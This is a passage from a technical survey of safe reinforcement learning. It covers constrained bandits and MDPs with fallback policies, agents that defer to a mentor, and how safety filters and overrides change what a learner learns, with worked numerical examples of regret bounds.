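The first term is the regret from ordinary learning, and the second is the regret added by the revenue condition. With four alternatives and a million rounds, the first term is 2,000 and the second is 80, ignoring constants and logarithms. A simpler algorithm would play the fallback until it had saved enough to cover everything an ordinary learner might lose, which would take 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 rounds before its first experiment.

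Wu and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that meets the condition has, in some problem, a regret of at least the order of the larger of √(KT) and K/(αμ₀). Conservative UCB is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. This lower bound holds even if the company checks its revenue only once, at the end. For rewards that depend linearly on known features of each arm, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) showed that the regret that the condition adds can stop growing with time. If an opponent can choose the rewards, the added regret in Wu and colleagues' analysis rises to KL²/(αμ₀)², and they did not settle whether this increase is necessary.

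The allowance works better for limiting lost revenue than for preventing accidents. After 9,000 rounds with the fallback, the learner could play an arm that earns nothing 1,000 times in a row and still meet the condition. A long record of safe driving doesn't make a crash acceptable, so safety limits usually apply to each round or episode separately.

### When the best safe action lies on the limit

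Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, applied a limit to every round. One of their examples is an electricity company that sets prices to manage demand without overloading the grid. An action x is a list of numbers, and its expected loss is μᵀx for some unknown list μ. The action is safe if

μᵀBx ≤ c

where the company knows B and c. It measures the loss after each action, but not the left-hand side of the limit.

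The Safe-LUCB algorithm starts by taking T₀ random actions from a small set that is safe for every possible μ. It then picks the action with the lowest optimistic loss among those that are safe for every μ in the confidence set. The random phase reduces the uncertainty about where the limit lies to about 1/√T₀.

If the best safe action lies a distance Δ inside the limit and the learner knows Δ, about 1/Δ² rounds of random exploration, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, are enough to certify that action. From then on, Safe-LUCB learns like an ordinary optimistic algorithm, and its regret grows with √T.

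If the best safe action lies exactly on the limit, the learner can't certify it after any fixed number of rounds. Each later round falls short by about 1/√T₀, so the total loss is roughly

T₀ + T/√T₀

A random phase of about T^(2/3) rounds balances the two terms and gives a regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. The bound also holds when the learner doesn't know Δ.

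The slower rate applies whenever safety permanently raises the learner's loss, because some unsafe action has a lower loss than the best safe one. Amani and colleagues assume that the available actions form a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members. When Δ is positive, the best safe action lies strictly inside the limit. If some unsafe action had a lower loss, a small step towards it would still be safe and would lower the loss, so the original action could not have been the best safe one. A positive Δ therefore means that the best safe action is also the best of all.

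*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) achieves √T regret even when the best policy lies on the limit. Its learner has more information, because it measures the cost of each action separately and knows one safe action and its cost. The limit is also looser, since it applies to the expected cost of a policy that may choose at random. The algorithm considers only policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

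The algorithm explores without a random phase by giving uncertain rewards a larger bonus than the penalty it gives uncertain costs. If the learner can't yet certify the best policy as safe, it can certify a mixture of that policy and the safe action, and the larger bonus makes up for the safe action's lower reward. The regret is of order p√T/m, where p is the number of features that describe an action and m is the slack between the cost limit and the safe action's cost.

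In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024), Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett extended the approach to a limit on every single action and replaced the factor 1/m with

1 + (1 − r₀)/m

where r₀ is the safe action's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that the √T rate doesn't carry over directly to Amani and colleagues' problem, except in special cases. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) has a similar bound for an algorithm that is easier to compute, and cites a proof by Gangrade and colleagues that no algorithm can improve on √T.

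### Mixing an experiment with the fallback

The slack m also appears in the bounds for constrained MDPs, where the agent passes through many states in each episode and the budget limits the episode's expected cost. Suppose the budget is 0.10, which could mean a 10% chance of a crash. The learner proposes a new policy that might cost as much as 0.12. It can still try this policy in some episodes if it draws lots at the start of each one and otherwise uses the fallback. Let d be the budget, w the new policy's pessimistic cost, f the fallback's cost and λ the fallback's share of episodes. The average cost just meets the budget if

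λf + (1 − λ)w = d, which gives λ = (w − d)/(w − f)

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses S-OPS, an algorithm that uses this rule. The table applies the rule to four fallbacks.

| Fallback's cost | Slack | Fallback's share of episodes | Fallback episodes per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 33% | 0.5 |
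| 0.09 | 0.01 | 67% | 2 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 95% | 20 |

The last column is 0.02 divided by the slack. Halving the slack doubles the number of fallback episodes each experiment requires, and a fallback that costs exactly 0.10 allows no experiments.

The regret from the same mixture can be temporary or permanent. If more data show that the new policy's true cost is 0.09, the learner can use it in every episode, and the reward lost until then was regret from learning. If the true cost is 0.12, the learner must keep mixing forever, and the lost reward is part of the permanent gap.

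The budget holds only on average over the draw. When the agent draws the new policy, the chance of a crash in that episode may be 12%. These papers still report zero violations because they count the expected cost before the draw. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sets stricter limits that apply to every step, so a low cost at one step can't offset a high cost at another, but it allows violations while the agent explores.

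### Learning without exceeding the budget

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent can stay within such a budget in every episode, with high probability, and still have regret of order √T. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is given a fallback policy and its exact cost, but not the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. In each episode it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

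At first even the fallback fails this test, because the agent has little data on where its actions lead. OptPess-LP therefore plays only the fallback until the fallback's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. With a budget of 0.1, the estimate for a fallback that costs 0.06 has to be within 0.02 of the true cost. For a fallback that costs 0.02, it has to be within 0.04, which takes about a quarter as many episodes. Once the estimate is close enough, policies similar to the fallback also pass the test, and the agent can start to improve.

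The proof uses the mixture to bound the reward lost to the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the best safe policy has a cost of exactly d, and the agent's pessimistic estimate adds an error e. To pass the test, the mixture must use the fallback in a fraction e/(m + e) of episodes, which is at most e/m. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over T episodes is about 2√T, so the mixture loses at most about 2√T/m episodes' worth of reward. OptPess-LP adds a bonus to uncertain rewards instead of choosing between the policies at random. The bonus is large enough to make up for the mixture's loss, and it contains the factor 1/m.

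With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a slack below 1, the regret is at most of the order of

H³ · √(S³AT) / m + H⁵S³A / m²

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) makes the agent optimistic about the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. This reduces the first term by a factor of √S, which is ten for an MDP with 100 states. DOPE also begins by playing only the fallback, for on the order of S²AH⁴/m² episodes.

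That can be a long time even in a tiny problem. In one of Bura and colleagues' simulations, a device plays media from a buffer of up to 20 packets and can use a faster connection. An episode has ten steps, the budget allows five uses of the fast connection on average, and the fallback uses it once. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes of the fallback. Until then, DOPE's regret bound is also uninformative because it exceeds the most that an agent could lose.

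In simulations averaged over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP both stayed within the budget. OptPess-LP used the fallback for so long that its regret was still growing linearly after DOPE's had begun to slow. Regret growth slowed fastest for an algorithm that was allowed to exceed the budget while learning, but that algorithm violated the constraint heavily.

### What a more cautious fallback costs

Under the mixing rule, a fallback with an expected cost of 0.02 leaves 80% of episodes for experiments, while one with an expected cost of 0.06 leaves 67%. A more cautious fallback, meaning one with a lower expected cost, can therefore permit more exploration. A cart that brakes gently isn't cautious in this sense, because it needs more room to stop.

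But a cautious fallback usually earns less. Suppose the new policy earns 10 per episode and the 0.06 fallback earns 6. Each experiment then requires half an episode of the fallback and loses 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the more cautious 0.02 fallback earns 2, each experiment requires a quarter of an episode and loses 0.25 × 8, also 2. The cautious fallback therefore loses less per experiment only if it earns more than 2. Pacchiano and colleagues' ratio of lost reward to slack, (1 − r₀)/m, gives the same comparison. It equals 10 for both fallbacks if a reward of 10 counts as 1 on their scale.

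Bura and colleagues tested DOPE with several fallbacks and found slightly lower regret with the less cautious ones. Each fallback was the best policy for a tighter budget, so the less cautious ones presumably earned more reward, which outweighed their smaller slack. An engineer choosing a fallback therefore needs to consider both reward and slack, and relying on theorems that include only slack can lead to the wrong choice.

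Slack also depends on what engineers can prove about the fallback. If its true cost is 0.02 but they can guarantee only 0.09, the learner has a slack of 0.01. Zuo and Stradi allow for this by requiring only an upper bound on the fallback's cost. Testing the fallback for longer before learning starts could tighten that bound and allow more exploration with the same fallback.

### Finding a better fallback first

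An agent that starts with little slack can also use its first experiments to look for a safer policy. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, does this when rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. It picks the policy that would have the most slack under the most favourable plausible model, and tries it in a mixture with the original fallback. It stops searching once it has a policy whose guaranteed slack is at least half the largest slack still plausible. S-OPS then maximises reward in the remaining episodes, using that policy as its fallback.

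Zuo and Stradi first proved that S-OPS alone has a regret of order √T/m, where the earlier analysis had given √T/m² for a slack below 1. With the search, the regret falls to the order of

√T/M + 1/(mM)

Suppose the budget is 0.10, the known fallback has a cost of 0.09, and the safest policy has a cost of 0.02. Then m is 0.01 and M is 0.08, and MA-OPS ends its search with a fallback whose cost is at most 0.06. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, √T/m is 100,000, while the two terms of the new bound are 12,500 and 1,250.

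They also proved that no algorithm that stays within the budget can improve on these two terms, except by logarithmic factors. The first term is unavoidable because small differences in cost are hard to detect. For example, if a rewarding action has a cost of either 0.100 or 0.101, a million episodes are barely enough to tell which. The agent therefore has to act as if the cost were 0.101 and use the safest policy in about 1.2% of episodes. That is more than 12,000 episodes, even if the action was within the budget.

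The second term comes from the search for an action with large slack. Suppose one of two actions has slack M, but the agent doesn't know which. A policy that is safe in both cases can choose these actions in only about m/M of episodes, which is one in eight here. Telling the actions apart takes about 1/M² (156) observations, so the agent needs about 1,250 episodes before it can safely rely on either.

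### Which gaps remain

The table leaves out logarithms and the factors for the numbers of features, states, actions and steps, except in the first row.

| Algorithm | Compared with | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | The best arm of all | √(KT) + K/(αμ₀) | The same |
| Safe-LUCB, best action on the limit | The best safe action | T^(2/3) | √T |
| OptPess-LP | The best safe policy | √T/m + 1/m² | √T/M |
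| MA-OPS | The best safe policy | √T/M + 1/(mM) | The same |

*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proved the lower bound for bandits with random losses. It also applies to OptPess-LP's problem, because a bandit is an MDP with one-step episodes. MA-OPS closes most of the gap between this lower bound and OptPess-LP's upper bound. Its guarantee holds for rewards that change arbitrarily, so it also covers rewards that don't.

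The bounds in the last row match only in T, m and M. Zuo and Stradi's lower bound uses one-step episodes with three actions, so it doesn't show how regret must grow with the numbers of states, actions and steps. Those numbers can determine which algorithm has the better guarantee. The main term for DOPE+, a 2025 successor to DOPE, depends on m instead of M but is otherwise smaller by a factor of √H. For 100-step episodes that factor is 10, so DOPE+ has the smaller main term unless M is more than ten times m.

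Amani and colleagues left open whether the T^(2/3) regret rate can be improved for the problem Safe-LUCB addresses. Later √T results cover only part of that problem.

All these algorithms except Conservative UCB also need a fallback with some slack before the first episode. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, doesn't need one and keeps the total violation below a constant, however long it runs. But that total is net, so episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it. For CV-OPS, a 2025 algorithm in Zuo and Stradi's comparison, the total includes every violation in full, and the bound on it is of order 1/M⁴, where M is the slack of the safest policy. If M is 0.08, that is about 24,000, before any factors for the size of the problem.

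## Deferring to a supervisor when no fallback is certified

Most of the learners with regret guarantees start from a fallback whose cost engineers can bound. For a new machine in an unfamiliar place, nobody may be able to supply such a fallback or a seed set of safe states. The agent can still hand a decision to a mentor, a person or trusted program that chooses the action for it. The mentor then acts as the fallback, although nobody has proved that its choices are safe, and the monitor becomes a rule for when to ask the mentor.

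Without prior knowledge or help, an agent can't learn safely even in a very small problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a trap, a state with reward 0 that the agent can never leave. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that tosses a coin loses about 500 units of reward on average over 1,000 steps, and any other rule does worse in one of the two worlds. A mentor who knows the right action solves the problem with one demonstration.

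### Why an optimal explorer enters traps

An agent that survives its first guess is still in danger if it has to keep exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are certain to become optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Let V be the agent's expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the agent's present position. The requirement is that

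V* − V → 0, with probability 1

This guarantee is weaker than a regret bound, because an agent in a trap can meet it by doing as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, which says that in the real environment no course of action brings V permanently close to 1. Under that assumption, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. They reason that a machine with no way left to destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act.

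For the proof, suppose a robot regularly passes a steep ramp, and each descent has a 1% chance of wrecking it. The robot has gone down 20 times and never does so again. Imagine an environment that matches the real one except that it gives the maximum reward forever after a 21st descent. The robot's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way. In the imagined one, it keeps declining a descent that would give it a value of 1, while its own value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven Assumption. It is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

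The same argument applies after any number of descents, so the robot has to go down the ramp infinitely often. Its chance of surviving n descents is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below 1% after 500 descents.

The theorem depends on the agent taking such contrived environments seriously. SafeOpt and its relatives rule most of them out by assuming smoothness, and they aim only for the best setting they can certify. An agent can also give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that can take a reward of 0.5 per step or try an action whose reward might rise to 1 at some unknown time. At the start, one try raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. After a failure at step 100, another try would lower it to at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and never finds out if the reward rises at step 1,000.

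### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to defer. Because it has a finite amount to learn, its probability of deferring falls to zero. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own beliefs, a wrong generalisation can still lead it into a trap.

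### Assuming the worst about new events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the agent's own actions cautious as well. Their agent takes its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

Suppose a robot can take a short cut or a longer route worth 0.5. The short cut is worth 0.8 under one model, which has a probability of 90%, and 0.7 under a second, which has a probability of 6%. Under a third, with a probability of 4%, the short cut ends in disaster and is worth 0. If β is 0.95, the robot considers only the first two models, whose probabilities add up to 96%, and takes the short cut. If β is 0.99, it also has to consider the third, so it takes the longer route.

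To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where X is the value of the mentor's policy in the world it drew, Y is the best worst-case value the agent can achieve by itself, and Z is a random positive number. If X is 0.8, Y is 0.5 and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with a probability of 15%. If every policy could be worthless in the worst case, it always asks.

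Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove a safety result for any event E that has never happened, provided a program can detect E within the computing limits that define the agent's models. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the initial probability of a model that matches reality until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set that the agent considers, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks something else or asks. The trap theorem used an imaginary heaven to force exploration, and this proof uses an imaginary hell to prevent it.

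The engineers never have to describe E, which is an advantage over a shield, but the agent must be extremely cautious. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%, although a long initial period under the mentor's control can raise w. The protection also ends if the mentor causes E first. Cohen and Hutter's agent can be computed in practice only for very simple classes of models, and their performance results describe the limit but not how long the agent takes to get there.

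Kosoy gives rates for a narrower problem, with finitely many states and N candidate hypotheses about the world and the mentor. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability. The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the mentor might take that action too. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor. Over a horizon of about 10,000 steps, its regret against the best possible policy is of order 10,000^(3/4), or 1,000, and it delegates about 10 times. Those figures leave out constants, and the regret bound also contains a factor of at least N^1.5. With ten hypotheses that factor is about 32, which makes the bound larger than the most the agent could lose.

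### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

A robot with cameras almost never sees the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, state the assumption this requires. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's choice there. Local generalisation means that

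|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Using the mentor's answer from a nearby situation x′ therefore adds little risk. If x is the slope of the ground and L is 0.01 per degree, reusing an answer from a 20° slope on a 21° slope adds at most one percentage point of risk.

The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. The usual goal of online learning, an average loss that shrinks to zero, is too weak here, because small risks at each step add up over a long run. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's.

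Local generalisation alone isn't enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Suppose the possible situations are divided into 10,000 small sections, each with its own right action, so that a request in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose also that L is 1 and the agent asks about hardly any of the sections. Half of its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000. Over a million steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In the worst case, any agent whose requests become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

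The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result assumes that the policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn, such as "slow down above some slope", with one unknown threshold. For classes like this one, the situations must also be spread out somewhat randomly, so that an opponent can't keep choosing points right beside the threshold.

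The algorithm assigns a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. At random steps, the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. At every step, it samples a policy according to these weights to get a proposed action. It then searches its earlier requests for help, counting only those it made because the situation was unfamiliar and in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the nearest of those situations is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The random requests limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

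The 2024 result covers only catastrophe, and an agent could avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward in environments with traps and no resets. Regret here is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, minus the agent's total reward. An agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore accumulates regret at every later step.

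The proof splits this regret into a part for reaching worse states than the mentor and a part for choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Each step's added chance of leaving the mentor's path can cost at most the reward of the remaining steps. The total regret over T steps is therefore at most T + 1 times the agent's added risk in the catastrophe problem. With n numbers describing each state, both the regret and the number of requests grow no faster than about

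T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This grows more slowly than T, so the share of steps on which the agent asks the supervisor falls to zero as T increases. The table shows how slowly that share falls when all constants are set to 1.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a request in a run of a million steps | Length of run for a 10% share | Time at 60 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ steps | 3 minutes |
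| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ steps | 5 hours |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² steps | 530 years |
| 16 | 67% | 10³⁴ steps | 5 × 10²⁴ years |

The last row corresponds to Chen and colleagues' quadrotor. The figures are upper bounds, so a real agent might need fewer requests. The paper describes the rate as barely sublinear for large n and suggests that recorded data could reduce the need to ask. The safety bound is also weak at these scales. With two variables and a million steps, its logarithmic factor puts the limit on added risk above 100%. The theorem shows that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, but it doesn't give a usable figure for a particular robot.

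### When there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy that can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to earn a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. If L is 1, committing at a distance of 3 can lose at most 3.

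An agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough. If every situation is very far from the familiar one, even a cautious agent can't tell a policy that works everywhere from one that is disastrous in those situations without risking the disaster. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted distance, and stops committing wherever its data show that committing does harm. For independent situations from a fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than time. The bound again worsens exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The algorithm also permits mistakes of limited size, so someone has to decide how large a loss the machine can survive.

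Partial knowledge of the environment can also replace a mentor. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) assumes that the agent knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. The paper uses this graph of possible transitions to identify regions that the agent can explore without getting stuck. A shield computed from a list of possible outcomes uses the same information.

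### What the mentor has to provide

In all the mentor models above, the mentor answers before anything else happens, but a moving machine keeps moving while it waits. Suppose the cart is coasting towards the wall at 4 m/s and its supervisor takes 2 seconds to reply. The cart covers 8 m in that time and then needs another 4 m to brake, so it has to ask at least 12 m from the wall. If it asks later, it has to start braking while it waits, so its safety again depends on the safety model. A fast machine that can ask for help therefore still needs a certified fallback, but the fallback only has to keep it safe until the answer comes, for example by stopping or, for an aeroplane, circling. Asking for help suits a robot arm that can hold still much better than a drone in a narrow corridor.

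The mentor also has to be available often enough. At the 32% rate in the table, one supervisor could serve about three machines, and no person can answer 60 questions a second. In practice, either a human mentor would have to take over for whole stretches or the mentor would have to be another program. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have its own human supervisor.

The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision has a 9.5% chance of causing one over 10,000 decisions, and an agent that matches this risk has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. A mentor who acts safely may still fail to recognise danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and colleagues point out that people avoid some dangerous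 sequences of actions only because they would never think of them. This favours asking the mentor what to do over asking the mentor to approve the agent's proposal.

Finally, the agent has to notice that it needs help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent can learn a goal that matches the real one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had already made mistakes. That internal state apparently didn't represent the coin, so the agent would not have recognised a coin in an unusual place as unfamiliar. A robot that has learned to ignore the colour of the floor could miss a wet patch in the same way. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues assumes that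 the agent can measure distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

A late request for help is still useful when a person can repair the damage. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot learns to detect and avoid states it can't get out of, and calls for help if it enters one anyway. In their example, a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and a person can put it back.

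## How overrides change what the learner learns

When a mentor, a brake or a shield overrides the learner, the machine performs a different action from the one the learner proposed. The designer has to decide how the learner should record that step. A poor choice can leave the learner proposing the same forbidden action forever, or relying on the monitor to correct it.

### What to record after an override

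*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to record a step in which the learner's action was overridden. The learner can record its own proposal with the reward and next state that followed. It can do the same but subtract a penalty from the reward. It can record the action the machine carried out. Or it can make two entries, one for its proposal with the penalty and one for the action carried out.

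Q-learning, a standard method, shows how much this matters. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows each action, and after every step it moves one estimate towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state s′.

Suppose the cart is 6 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, so the half-second check permits coasting and braking but not accelerating at 2 m/s². The learner's estimates are 6 for accelerating, 5 for coasting and 1 for braking. The learner proposes accelerating, but the fallback brakes instead, and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 2. With α = 0.5 and a penalty of 4, the estimates change as follows.

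| What the learner records | Accelerate | Coast | Brake | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accelerate |
| Its proposal | 4 | 5 | 1 | Coast |
| Its proposal, with the penalty | 2 | 5 | 1 | Coast |
| The action carried out | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | Accelerate |
| Both | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | Coast |

A learner that records only the action carried out never corrects its estimate of 6 for accelerating, because the monitor never lets it accelerate there. The error also spreads to earlier states, since their updates use the highest estimate in the next state. Krasowski and colleagues avoid this for masked learners by taking the maximum over permitted actions only.

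The penalty doesn't change the learner's next proposal here, but it matters half a second later, when the cart has coasted to 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s and the monitor permits only full braking. The cart then brakes whatever the learner proposes, so without a penalty all three estimates approach the same value and the learner has no reason to prefer braking. With the penalty, only braking keeps its full value. A learner trained without the penalty may do well while the monitor is active but drive into the wall once the monitor is removed.

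### Replacing, projecting or masking

What the learner learns also depends on how the monitor changes the action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods. Replacement swaps a forbidden action for the fallback's action or a random safe one. Projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one, as barrier filters and predictive filters do. Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions, as a pre-shield does.

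One version of masking for continuous actions rescales the learner's whole range. If the range is −2 to 2 and only −1 to 1 is safe, rescaling halves every action, including those that were already safe. The formula needs a safe range with the same centre as the full one, so it can leave out some safe actions. Masking also needs a monitor that can identify many safe actions at once, because a monitor that can verify only its own fallback would leave the learner no choice.

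Each method skews which actions the learner tries. A fixed fallback makes one action far more common than the learner's own choices would, and projection concentrates actions on the boundary of the safe range. Random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the safe actions, which helps exploration but makes it harder to use what the learner has already learned.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position. All three kept the machines safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and penalizing the learner for triggering the monitor improved training further. But both tasks reward holding a machine steady, so the safe action was usually also a good one. The ranking may not hold for tasks where the best route passes close to danger.

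### Proposals that all look the same

Projection causes a problem of its own, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). For the cart at 6 m and 4 m/s, the barrier filter with α = 1 allowed no action above −1 m/s². It therefore changes proposals of 2, 1 and 0 m/s² to −1 m/s², and all three lead to the same reward and next state. If the best action is −1.5 m/s², a learner that proposes 1 m/s² and then tries 0.9 and 1.1 gets the same result each time, so it can't tell from these trials that it should go lower.

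If the penalty is proportional to the squared correction, the learner can reduce it by moving its proposals back toward the safe range. With a weight of 1, the penalties for the three proposals are 9, 4 and 1. A constant penalty would be the same for all three.

The designer can also choose whether to make the projection part of the environment, so that the learner sees only its effects, or the last layer of the policy, so that the training signal passes through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same either way. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, even the individual updates are identical. With deterministic policies, however, a projection inside the policy always blocks the part of the training signal perpendicular to the boundary, while one in the environment blocks it only if the learner's value estimates are accurate. A somewhat inaccurate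 estimate can therefore help when the projection is in the environment.

The experiments are consistent with this. They covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy management, with seven training runs per setting. For deterministic policies without any remedy, putting the projection in the environment clearly worked better than putting it inside the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several runs with the projection inside the policy never converged. Adding training terms that penalise corrections fixed this, and the best of the improved versions matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks. The improved versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

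The penalty can also hurt performance because it changes what the learner is maximising. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, it slightly worsened the results for random policies. On the pendulum, a large penalty weight could reduce performance considerably.

A learner can still learn correctly despite aliasing. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed that projection generally disrupts Q-learning but a simple alternative avoids the problem. For policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well, simple corrections remove the bias. With random policies, for example, the learner can combine the value of the action carried out with the probability of the action it proposed.

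### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a good enough filter does not lower the performance a learner can eventually reach. Let Ω be the largest set of states in which some policy is certain to keep the system safe, like a shield's winning region. An action is safe in a state s if every possible next state lies in Ω. Call the set of such actions A(s). A perfect filter φ turns each proposal a into an action φ(s, a) such that

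φ(s, a) is in A(s) for every a, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is in A(s)

It intervenes only when the proposed action could take the system out of Ω. Most backup filters are stricter because they rely on one fallback.

The theorem shows that the system never leaves Ω during training, and that any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place. It also shows that a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment is within ε of the best policy that is safe in the strictest sense, provided it runs through the same filter after training.

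The proof of the third part rests on one equality. As the learner runs through all its possible proposals, the filter's output runs through exactly the safe actions, so

max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over a in A(s) of Q(s, a)

For the cart at 6 m, suppose coasting is worth 5 and braking is worth 2. Proposing to accelerate is then also worth 2, because it results in braking. The highest value is 5, both among all three actions and among the two permitted ones. These two maximums are equal in every state, so the filtered problem and the safe problem have the same best value, and the learner needs no information about the filter.

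The same reasoning gives a weaker result for a stricter filter. If the monitor also blocked coasting, the learner could reach only the best policy the monitor still allowed, which is worth 2 in this state.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter stay fixed, so it doesn't directly cover a shield that changes as the learner gathers data. Convergence also requires the algorithm's usual conditions, including enough exploration, to hold with the filter in place. The result gives no rate of convergence, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. The rate matters because aliasing can flatten part of the value estimate, and a learner that follows local slopes can stall there even though the filter hasn't made the best policy any worse.

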